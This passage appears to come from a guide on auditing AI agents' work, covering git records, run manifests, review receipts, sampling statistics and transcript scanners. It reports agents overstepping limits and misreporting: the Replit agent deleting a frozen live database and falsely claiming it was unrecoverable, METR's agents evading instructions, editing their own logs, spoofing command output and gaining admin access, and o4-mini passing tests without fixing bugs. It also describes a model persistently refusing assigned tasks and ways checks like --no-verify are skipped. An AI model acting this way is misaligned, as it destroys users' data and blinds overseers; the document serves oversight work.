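Git can also show the difference between any two commits, known as a diff, so a reviewer can read the 12 lines an agent changed instead of a 2,000-line script. If a result was right 1,000 commits ago and is wrong now, git can find the commit that broke it by testing the middle commit, discarding half the range and repeating. That takes about ten tests, but someone has to write a test that can tell a right result from a wrong one, and the old commits must still run.

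Anyone with a copy of the repository can restore a committed version of a file. Git generally can't restore work that nobody committed, or anything outside the repository, such as a live database.

### The agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The project was under a freeze on all changes, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

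The agent then told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but that the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. The AI Incident Database entry reports that the agent's false claim delayed the recovery. It also reports significant data loss, which is hard to reconcile with Lemkin's account that he got the data back.

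An earlier snapshot saved this database, which committing the code to git would not have done. Lemkin nearly didn't use the snapshot because he believed the agent. When questioned afterwards, the agent said that it had panicked, but an explanation that a model generates after the event is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. A log of the agent's commands would at least show which one deleted the data, and when. Most of the public account comes from Lemkin's posts.

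METR's investigators no longer recalled what some of their early sweeps had looked for. One commit per sweep, containing the prompt, the list of transcripts and the output, would have preserved that information. Parts of their report also rest on experiments that they ran on a smaller, earlier set of transcripts and were unable to repeat on the full set. Saved prompts and code would have made those experiments easier to repeat, though they might not have been enough in the time available.

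### Five rules that tools can enforce

A team can start enforcing the rules below in order. The first three make the record accurate, and the last two stop an agent from changing or adding to it without review.

#### Give each agent its own working copy

Two agents working in the same folder can overwrite each other's files, and one agent's commit can include the other's half-finished changes. Giving each agent its own branch (a separate line of commits) doesn't prevent this if both still edit the same folder. Git's worktree command gives each branch its own folder.

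Git worktrees give each agent its own folder but share one repository, so an agent in one folder can delete another agent's branch. Separate copies of the repository with separate credentials give better protection. In CrossAudit, the agent that writes the work and the model that reviews it use different repositories, and neither has credentials to change the other's. However, Dong and Chen acknowledge that their example CrossAudit setup shares one access token between the two automated workflows, so the separation there depends on how it is configured.

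When agents work on separate branches, someone has to merge them and resolve conflicts where two agents changed the same lines. Each agent's copy may also need its own software and data.

#### Commit before and after each run

An agent should commit its code before a run to record the version that produces the result. After the run, it should commit the output with the hash of the first commit. Without both commits, an agent can produce a figure, edit the script and leave a result that no existing version of the code can reproduce.

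At two commits per run, fifty runs produce 100 commits, and the history becomes tedious to read. Frequent commits can also include files that should have been left out. Dong and Chen planned a test with planted errors and meant to publish only a hash of the answer key, so that reviewers could not see the answers. Because of a mistake in their `.gitignore` file, the key itself had been public since the first commit.

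#### Refuse to run uncommitted code

A short script can use git to check whether any file has changed since the last commit, and stop if one has. Otherwise, a result could be recorded with the hash of a commit even though it came from code edited after that commit.

The script also has to cover ignored files, because git normally leaves them out of its list of changes. If the analysis reads an ignored data file, the script should record that file's hash.

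An agent with a terminal can bypass such a script by running the analysis directly. A team can guard against this by accepting only results that a separate machine produced from a commit. The rule also slows down exploration, when an agent may try 30 small changes in an hour. To avoid this, the team can allow quick runs in a scratch folder but keep their output out of reports.

#### Protect the history on the server

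Git can run checks on the agent's own machine before each commit, but the agent can skip most of them by adding `--no-verify` to the command. Rules on the server are harder to avoid. They can block forced updates, which replace commits that others may already have used, and prevent branches from being deleted. These rules stop an agent from removing an embarrassing version from the server, as long as the agent doesn't have an administrator's password.

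They also make legitimate corrections harder. If someone commits a password or patient records, an administrator has to lift the protection, remove the data from every affected commit and tell everyone with a copy.

Dong and Chen's live version of CrossAudit had no such protection for its review records. Its controlling software checked each new review commit, so it could detect a rewritten history but not prevent one. They also found that the normal process never called the software that verified receipts, and that one check could never fail. A team should therefore test each rule by trying to break it.

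#### Review before merging

The server can block an agent's branch from merging into the main branch until someone else approves the diff. It should cancel the approval if the agent adds another commit, because the reviewer has not seen the new code. The agent must not have access to the reviewer's account.

This keeps unreviewed work out of the main version, but it takes time. In Dong and Chen's deployment, the median model review took six minutes, and the median gap between reviews was 34 minutes. They did not record how much human attention the repairs took.

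Some systems publish a failing verdict but let the work through anyway. Dong and Chen consider this worse than publishing no verdict, because a reader will assume the work was stopped.

### Why a rule is stronger than an instruction

Suppose an agent told to "use git" commits its work properly on 98% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that 50 runs are all recorded is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The missing runs may also be the ones that matter most, since an agent struggling with an error may be more likely to skip a commit.

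Agents sometimes break plain instructions. The Replit agent made changes after being told not to. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that the agents' instructions clearly limited them to one intended vulnerability, and that the agents discussed this limit extensively and went to enormous effort to get around it. These cases are known because something went wrong, so they don't show how often agents disobey. In the closest measurement, by Smyth and colleagues, agents mostly failed to disclose the files they had left unread, even though the prompt had asked them to explain how they scoped the review.

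An instruction can also fail when the model follows it. Dong wanted a second review of one study by a model that did not know the result. The prompt left out the figures and included an instruction to calculate them first, but two of the files it listed for the model to consult contained the figures. Dong concluded that the review had not been blind. Removing those files would have made it blind whether or not the model followed the instruction.

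Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to the deletion with changes of this kind. According to Fortune, the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. With the databases separated, an agent working on the development database can't reach the live one, so a freeze no longer depends on the agent obeying it.

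### What git leaves out

Git stores only the files that someone gives it, and much of what determines the result of an agent's work never becomes a file.

| What is missing | Why it matters | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Large data | Every full copy of a repository contains every version, so big files soon make it unusable | A hash of each file, and where to find a stored copy |
| Software environment | The same code can give different results with other package versions | The version of every package, or the hash of a container image that holds them all |
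| Random seeds | Sampling and model training may differ on every run | The seed for each random step |
| Exact model version | A general model name may refer to a newer model next month | The dated name, such as claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, and all settings |
| Prompts | One extra sentence can change what a reviewer flags | The full text, including any instructions the software adds |
| Tool calls | The final files don't show which commands the agent ran or which files it read | Each command, its output and the time |
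| Failed runs | A result that appeared once in ten attempts looks like one that appeared every time | An entry when each run starts, and another when it ends |
| Discarded analyses | Readers can't tell whether the agent chose the analysis after seeing the results | Every analysis tried, and the reason for dropping it |

The last row can matter more than all the others. If an agent tests 20 unrelated ideas at the usual 5% threshold in data that contain no real effects, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Even a perfect record of that one analysis would mislead readers if it left out the other tests.

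An audit trail should record the full text of each prompt, even if it also records a hash, because a reader can use the hash to confirm that a given text is the right one but not to recover a lost text. It should also record the full text of every review. Dong kept the full text of only one reading of the short programs, so nobody can work out how often the eight readings together named the real defect.

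### Tools that record the rest

DataLad is a free program, built on git, that tracks large files and records commands. It keeps large files outside git's storage and commits a small pointer based on each file's hash. When someone starts an analysis with DataLad's `run` command, it records in the commit message the command, the declared input and output files, the folder and the exit code, which shows whether the program finished normally. The `rerun` command repeats the step from that record. By default, DataLad won't start a command if there are unsaved changes. It also doesn't automatically commit the result of a command that fails, so a team has to arrange to save failed runs.

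W3C PROV is a standard vocabulary for provenance, published by the World Wide Web Consortium in 2013. It describes entities, such as a data file; activities, such as a run of a script; and agents, which can be people, organisations or software. It also defines relations between them. For example, a run "used" a survey file, a table "was generated by" the run, and a model "acted on behalf of" a researcher. The standard lets different programs exchange these records, but someone still has to collect the information in them.

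Workflow Run RO-Crate puts similar information into a package that can accompany a published result. An RO-Crate is a folder of research files with a machine-readable description of its contents. The Workflow Run version also records which software ran, its inputs and its outputs, either for a whole workflow or for each step within it. Preparing one takes more work than keeping a run record, so it makes most sense for results that are shared outside the project.

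Experiment trackers, such as MLflow and Weights & Biases, store the settings, scores and output files of each run in a database. They can keep a record of failed and discarded runs because they can create an entry as soon as a run starts. But they record only runs that send them data, and a user with enough access can delete entries.

Agent session logs record the prompts, replies and tool calls, which the other tools usually miss. Coding agents such as Claude Code keep these logs on the user's computer, where the agent may be able to edit them, so a team should copy them elsewhere while the agent works. The logs can contain passwords and private data, so they may need the same protection as the data. The logs should also record the time of every action. METR had to estimate these times for the Hugging Face transcripts.

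Even a full log of completed runs may not show that a run went unreported. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) describes an agent-evaluation system that issues a ticket for each assignment before the run enters the system, so a ticket with no matching result shows that a result is missing. Tickets were issued only for a new experiment. The system could also check 1,392 older records, but without tickets it could not show whether any others were missing.

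### Tying a verdict to a version

A receipt in CrossAudit connects a review's verdict to the exact work under review. Dong and Chen require it to contain:

- the hash of the commit that the reviewer read;
- a manifest, which lists the path and hash of each file in the reviewed work;
- the versions of the rulebook, the automatic checks and the prompt;
- the declared identity of the reviewing model;
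- the commit that contains the review report.

The reviewing side builds the manifest from the commit, so the agent that wrote the work can't leave an awkward file out of it. If a receipt is missing, out of date or inconsistent, the software should block the next step and ask a person to decide.

The audit trail should record which version of the rulebook a program was reviewed under, because the same work can pass under one set of rules and fail under another. This happened when Dong added one sentence to the reviewer's instructions.

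Dong's version of CrossAudit also calculates a hash over all the findings. Someone who distrusts the project's owner can recalculate the hash from the saved evidence and see whether anyone has altered a finding since the verdict.

Receipts have several gaps. Dong and Chen's public software saves the processed reports but not the raw requests to the model or its raw replies, so a reader can't check whether the software interpreted a reply correctly. The software takes the model's name from a settings file, and nothing proves which model answered. The person in charge can also repeat a review until it passes and publish only the last attempt. Dong and Chen suggest signed uploads and public logs, which would give an outside party evidence of the earlier attempts.

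*CATP* (2026) describes digitally signed receipts for decisions about whether an agent may take an action. Each log entry depends on the one before, much as git commits do, and the receipt covers the entries up to the decision. The receipt takes its policy information from the entry made at the time of the decision, so editing the policy file later doesn't change what the receipt shows. But the receipt gives no evidence about later entries, or about other logs the operator did not disclose.

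### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The Hugging Face incident shows why investigators need logs that agents can't change. The agents found log files of their own actions that they could edit, and METR reports that they commonly did. The transcripts METR read were unaffected because a different system had recorded them.

Even with a separate log, some transcripts contained altered entries because agents had interfered with the software that ran their commands and returned the results. One agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". The recorder was working normally and saved the false result it received. Protecting a log therefore also requires protecting the software that sends it results.

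The message board was less well protected. OpenAI copied it on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the messages, since it saw no successful attempt and little reason to try, but it couldn't rule this out. Daily copies to another system would have shown whether messages from most of the period had been altered.

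It is sensible for the runner to send each log entry to a separate account as soon as the entry is written. The agent's credentials should not allow it to change or delete anything in that account. The check scripts, the rulebook and the reviewer's instructions need the same protection, because an agent that can edit a check can make its own work pass.

### Tracing one number

In the survey from the previous section, 1,000 people have scores in one file and regions in another. Suppose a report in March gives the mean score as 52.0 and an updated report in June gives it as 50.0. A colleague wants to know where the new figure came from. Each run has a manifest, which here covers the whole run as well as the files. The hashes are invented and shortened.

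| Field | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Run number | 014 | 031 |
| Result | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| Code commit | 7c1e9a2 | e04b57d |
| Command | `python mean_score.py` | `python mean_score.py` |
| Hash of survey file | 91fd… | 91fd… |
| Hash of region file | 3ab8… | c620… |
| Hash of container image | 58e1… | 58e1… |
| Random seed, for the confidence interval | 11 | 11 |
| Rows read from the survey | 1,000 | 1,000 |
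| Rows used | 1,000 | 900 |
| Agent's model, prompt and session log | Model name, two file paths | Model name, two file paths |
| Start, end and exit code | Recorded | Recorded |
| Hash of results file | 0d7a… | b93f… |

The colleague works backwards from the June report:

1. A note beside 50.0 gives the results file and run number 031.
2. The colleague finds that run's manifest, checks that the results file still has the hash b93f…, and copies commit e04b57d into an empty folder.
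3. The colleague fetches the two data files, calculates their hashes and confirms that they match the manifest.
4. With the same container image and seed, the colleague runs the command and gets 50.0.

Every link holds, so the number does follow from that code and data, but it is wrong. The two manifests point to the region file as the place to look, because its hash changed and the number of rows used fell by 100. The survey file and the software environment did not change, and a diff between the two commits shows changes only to the report's wording.

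The colleague compares the two region files and finds that the June version lacks the leading zeros in one site's ID numbers. The session log shows that the agent had re-saved the file with the IDs stored as numbers. Without the manifests, the colleague would have had no quick way to tell whether the code, the data or the software had made the two means differ. If nobody had kept the March region file, the colleague could have told from its hash that the file had changed, but not how.

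In practice, audit trails often don't reach back to the raw material. In Dong's project, one command regenerates four figures and a table from saved records and checks that each exactly matches the copy in the manuscript. Dong tested the command on a fresh copy of the repository. Regenerating the records requires either a separate archive of the models' readings or new calls to models that may answer differently. Dong plans to release the repository with a later version of the paper, so outsiders can't yet repeat the test.

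### Errors that records have exposed

Version control is particularly useful for showing the order of events. Dong registered one analysis plan a day after committing the result it was meant to predict. The document containing the plan wrongly stated that the plan came first, and Dong later withdrew it. In Dong and Chen's test, one reviewer caught 38 of 43 planted errors under the scoring rules fixed beforehand, and all 43 under rules widened after its answers were in the repository. A model from another company pointed this out when it reviewed the project, and Dong and Chen now treat 38 as the score to report. People can forge commit dates, so this evidence is better for catching honest mistakes than fraud.

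In Dong and Chen's live deployment on a computational chemistry project, the system raised 23 distinct problems over 21 reviews. For 20 of these, a later commit named the problem and a further review confirmed the repair. The first review blocked the work because file hashes did not match the manifest and the commit record had faults. But the project had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these problems the researchers would have found anyway, or how much sooner the system found them.

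Dong cites a 2025 study by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah that provides some more direct evidence that records help a reviewer. In that study, a model checking the work of AI research systems detected known flaws far better with the logs and code than with the paper alone. This supports keeping logs and giving them to the reviewer. The study did not test whether forcing agents to commit their work reduces errors, and the case for that requirement rests mainly on reasoning and on incidents like those above.

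Someone still has to read the record. In one of Dong's experiments, the software showed the reviewers the wrong program in 384 readings. Every automatic check passed because the checks only confirmed that all conditions showed the same program, not that it was the right one. The agent running the study eventually noticed the error while reading a rating sheet, which included a program that returned exactly the answer the hidden tests were supposed to reject.

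## What should a person check, and how much?

Agents can now produce code, logs and claims faster than people can read them. Anyone checking an agent's work therefore has to choose what to read, and needs to know how much they can conclude from a partial check.

### When output doubles

The best-documented case is a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI tools to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. (These averages cover the 564 developers active in at least three months.) AI may not explain the whole increase, since the estimated gain is 1.46 times with stricter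 controls for changes that affected everyone.

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests with no human review therefore rose from 11% to 32%. If both sets of figures start from about the same months, the number with no human review grew roughly ninefold.

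The company's usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These figures are reasonable evidence that the extra code did not cause widespread, obvious breakage. But a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, and people were reviewing a smaller share of the changes. Rapid growth can also lower the revert rate, because new changes count toward the total immediately while their faults may take months to appear. And when there are more changes, a flat rate still means more reverts.

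Revert rates would be even less informative for research code. The analysis that dropped 100 survey respondents raised no error, so nothing would have prompted anyone to revert it.

Some public projects also get little human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 points lower. That gap disappeared when the study weighted each contributor equally. For a highly automated group that the study calls fleet operators, the rate was already down at about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents came into use, and later fell below 30%. Agents therefore don't fully explain the group's low rate.

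### How much a sample can show

#### Checking some of the claims

Suppose an agent's report makes 600 claims. A person checks 60 of them, drawn at random, and finds no errors. If a share p of all the claims were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be about:

(1 − p)⁶⁰

This chance falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. So, with 95% confidence, at most about 5% of the claims are wrong, or about 30 of the 600. The exact limit is slightly lower, about 27, because the sample is a tenth of the whole report. When a sample has no errors, a shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of claims checked.

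If the person had found one error, the limit would be about 7.7%, or 46 claims. To be equally confident that fewer than six of the 600 claims were wrong, they would have to check about 235 of them and find no errors.

The calculation works only if the sample is random. METR's investigators mostly read transcript passages that an agent had chosen, so the calculation doesn't apply to those passages. A random sample is also unlikely to catch a single error. If only one of the 600 claims is wrong, a sample of 60 has a one in ten chance of including it.

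#### Planting faults

A team can estimate an agent's recall by planting faults and counting how many the agent reports. If it finds 12 of 20 planted faults, its estimated recall is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. That interval is narrow enough to distinguish a useful reviewer from a useless one, but too wide to choose between two reasonable ones. Finding 60 of 100 would narrow it to about 50% to 69%.

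The interval accounts only for chance variation in a small sample, not for the difference between planted faults and real ones. Planted faults can be easier or harder to find. Mahmud's planted hardware bugs were easier to find than real ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), people found the planted bugs harder to spot than the natural ones, though a person had already caught all of the natural bugs once.

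OpenAI paid contractors to edit bugs into model-written code and to describe each one as if they had caught it in a code review. To keep the bugs subtle, the contractors also had to test each one on a reviewing model and confirm that the model missed it in at least one of three attempts.

A research team can use a simpler version of this procedure:

1. Make a copy of the project, so that no planted fault can reach the real results.
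2. Plant the kinds of fault that would do the most damage, such as dropped rows, a wrong unit or a reversed label.
3. Keep the list of faults somewhere the agent can't read it.
4. Count a fault as found only if the agent identifies it.
5. Run the same review on an unaltered copy and count the false alarms.

The results apply to one model, one prompt and one kind of material, so the team should repeat the test when any of these changes.

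#### Reading what the agent did not flag

Seeded faults can't show how many real ones the agent missed. For that, somebody has to read items that the agent passed over.

Suppose an agent searches 10,000 log entries for a certain behaviour and flags 200. A person reads all 200 and confirms 150, so precision is 75%. The person then reads a random 300 of the 9,800 unflagged entries and finds three more real cases. Three in 300 is 1%, which suggests that the agent missed about 98 cases. Its estimated recall is:

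150 ÷ (150 + 98) = 60%

This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on three cases. The 95% interval for the share of real cases among the unflagged entries runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The agent may therefore have missed from 20 to 284 cases, which would put its recall anywhere from 88% down to 35%.

| Unflagged entries read | Real cases found | Estimated misses (95% interval) | Estimated recall (95% interval) |
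|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 98 (20–284) | 60% (35–88%) |
| 1,200 | 12 | 98 (51–171) | 60% (47–75%) |

Even if the person checked 300 unflagged entries and found no real cases, by the rule of three there could still be about 98 misses among the 9,800, and recall could be as low as about 60%. All these figures also assume that the person recognises every real case, which is doubtful for something as subtle as an altered log.

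A person can make better use of the same hours by reading more of the entries where mistakes are most likely. If the agent scores each entry, the person can sample heavily just below the cut-off and lightly elsewhere, then scale up the results for each group separately. Chao's bound needs no extra reading, but it can badly undercount the faults that all the reviewers tend to miss.

### How two government institutes test their scanners

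The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test AI agents and have more transcripts than their staff can read. They use scanners, which are programs or models that search transcripts for a particular pattern.

#### Reading before scanning

In an early case study, UK AISI had 6,390 transcripts from nine models attempting cybersecurity tasks. Staff first read a selection of failed attempts at ten of the tasks and noticed that some models were refusing to do the work. They then used ordinary code to measure how common the refusals were.

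About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were versions of an apology for not complying. The model had not seriously attempted these tasks, so its failures were little evidence of its ability. Simply counting messages led the staff to this problem, which a table of pass rates would have hidden.

The institute acknowledges that its manual reading followed no strict procedure and could not put a limit on how common a problem was. It also checked some behaviours in only a subset of the transcripts.

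#### Building and validating a scanner

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a fuller method. Staff from both institutes, METR and several other organisations wrote it. The guide uses UK AISI's open-source tool, Inspect Scout, and its running example is a scanner for refusals.

The first version searched for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but it missed many because models phrase refusals in different ways. The researchers replaced it with a model that read whole transcripts and sorted them into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials on ten or twenty transcripts, this model sometimes continued the task in the transcript instead of grading it, so the researchers rewrote the prompt.

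To validate a scanner, the guide recommends these steps:

1. Run the scanner and draw a sample of its results that covers every category, including borderline cases.
2. If the scanner reports only positive cases, add a sample of the transcripts it did not flag.
3. Have people label the sample, ideally without seeing the scanner's answers or knowing what result the researchers expect. Use several people where the judgement is subjective.
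4. Compare the labels, study the disagreements, and revise the definitions.
5. Validate the scanner again after changing the model.

On 400 samples, the refusal scanner detected refusals with an F1 of 0.998 and assigned the correct one of the four categories 99% of the time. The guide names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 with these results, so it isn't clear which model produced them.

The score shows that a scanner can be very reliable for a fairly explicit behaviour, but the cases METR's tampering sweep missed suggest that it doesn't predict reliability on subtler ones. A researcher on the project also supplied the labels. The team then refined one definition after reviewing the errors and reran the scanner on the same validation set. A fresh set would give a fairer test, because a definition written to fix known errors will do well on them. Dubois and colleagues list the right size for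 a validation set as an open question.

#### Starting with too many flags

CAISI built a scanner to find agents that cheat on its tests. CAISI started with deliberately "overzealous" reviewers that flagged, for example, any internet search. Staff read the flags and narrowed the rules over time. Starting with broad rules makes sense because staff can see and remove false alarms, but they never see the cases the reviewers miss.

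Several other changes helped:

- The reviewing models gave the number of the relevant message, so that a person could go straight to the evidence.
- CAISI told them the intended solution to each task, which made them much better at recognising unintended ones.
- It gave examples both of what to flag and of what to leave alone.
- It ran several models and used their disagreements to find unclear rules.
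- It saved the human labels to test later versions of the scanner.

Staff confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, but CAISI warns that the scanner may have missed others. The true totals may therefore be higher than the published counts.

Random spot checks are not enough to catch rare events. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, the scanner found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed the tests on 5 of 498 tasks without properly fixing the bug. Someone who read 50 of the 498 transcripts at random would have had a 59% chance of missing all five.

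### Does a model's help make people better reviewers?

McAleese and colleagues provided early evidence that a model can do some of the checking. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code, and compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs, although the contractors spent about 50 minutes on each example.

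Contractors wrote more complete critiques with CriticGPT's help than alone when the bugs were ones people had originally found in ordinary work. The teams' critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered its output.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second person marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and its critiques may have swayed the raters. The code in the study was also mostly short, and the models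 are now old.

#### Looking only where the model points

Filtering a model's findings can't recover problems it missed. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed code, sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. The automated review strongly influenced how they worked. According to a summary of the experiment in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), developers concentrated on the parts of the code it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere.

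*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same experiment. With the automated review, developers found more minor issues, but they found no additional serious issues and saved no time. A newer model might suggest better places to look, but developers who look only there would still miss whatever the model missed.

Experts can also confirm a finding after only a partial check, or by asking a model to check it. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist accepted a criticism of a paper's code but admitted to not having gone through all of it. Another confirmed a finding by asking Claude Code. Both findings may well have been right, but a count of "human-verified" findings would give them the same weight as findings a person had traced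 line by line.

#### Explanations or evidence?

Several studies have compared different kinds of help with fact-checking and question answering. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were true. On the cases the model got wrong, people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than people without help. Those who saw only the evidence or only search results did not do worse.

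*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check a model's answers against a document. People accepted more answers when given a model-written explanation than when given only the document. When given retrieved passages, they accepted fewer and tended to reject answers too readily.

A probable reason is that an explanation makes opening the source feel unnecessary. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people relied on the evidence under every condition but consulted it less often when they also had an explanation. They went back to it when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed, so a fluent but wrong explanation may be the most dangerous kind.

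Help from a model doesn't always make people less accurate on questions the model gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which confidence was low. Showing people the model's leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right. On the 76 questions where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. This form of help was useful overall, but it did little to help people correct the model's mistakes.

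Most of these experiments used short questions, and some used people without specialist knowledge. A scientist checking code in their own field may be more resistant to a bad explanation, or may have less time to check it. Still, the safest design on this evidence gives the reviewer a link to the exact line of code, data row or log message and hides the model's explanation at first. The reviewer can write down a verdict, then open the explanation to look for anything they missed. None of these studies tested that order directly.

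### What to check first

A script should check the numbers first, so that people don't spend time confirming those it can match. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested this on 211 claims containing numbers in papers by AI agents. A strict script certified about half of the claims that people had traced to a source. A language model accepted nearly all the traceable claims, but also 19 of the 53 that were not traceable. Of the 52 claims that both the script and the model accepted, 51 were traceable. The study recommends using the model only to sort the remaining claims for a person to check.

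Suppose 600 claims remain after these checks. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take 100 hours, and the person has 15. That is enough for 90 claims, which the person might divide like this:

| Priority | What to check | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims that carry the conclusion | 15 |
| 2 | Surprising results | 10 |
| 3 | Data exclusions | 5 |
| 4 | A random sample of the rest | 60 |

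The person should trace **each claim that would change the conclusion if it were false** back to the raw data or the original log, along with the definitions it depends on. In the study of postal voting, the definition of universal mail voting mattered far more than the missing election races, so a reviewer with one hour should have spent it on the definition.

**Surprising results** are worth checking because they are often more likely to be errors than discoveries. Examples include effects much larger than expected and searches that find nothing where earlier work found plenty. But a person who checks only surprises will miss errors that produce unsurprising results, such as the survey mean of 50.0 that should have been 52.0.

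The person should check **data exclusions** next, because they can change every later number without being visible in the results. The person should get a list, produced by code, of every file, row and run that the analysis left out, with the reason for each. Rerunning the main analysis with the doubtfully excluded data put back shows whether those exclusions matter. The list should also include material the agent never opened, since agents rarely disclose this themselves.

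**The random sample** is for finding errors nobody thought to look for. A script should draw it, and the person should record the random seed so others can repeat the draw. If the agent was searching for something, part of the sample should come from the items it did not flag.

If the person finds an error in the sample, they should work out what caused it, search the whole report for other errors with the same cause, and correct them all. They then need a new random sample to estimate how many errors remain, because they have already corrected the errors in the old one.
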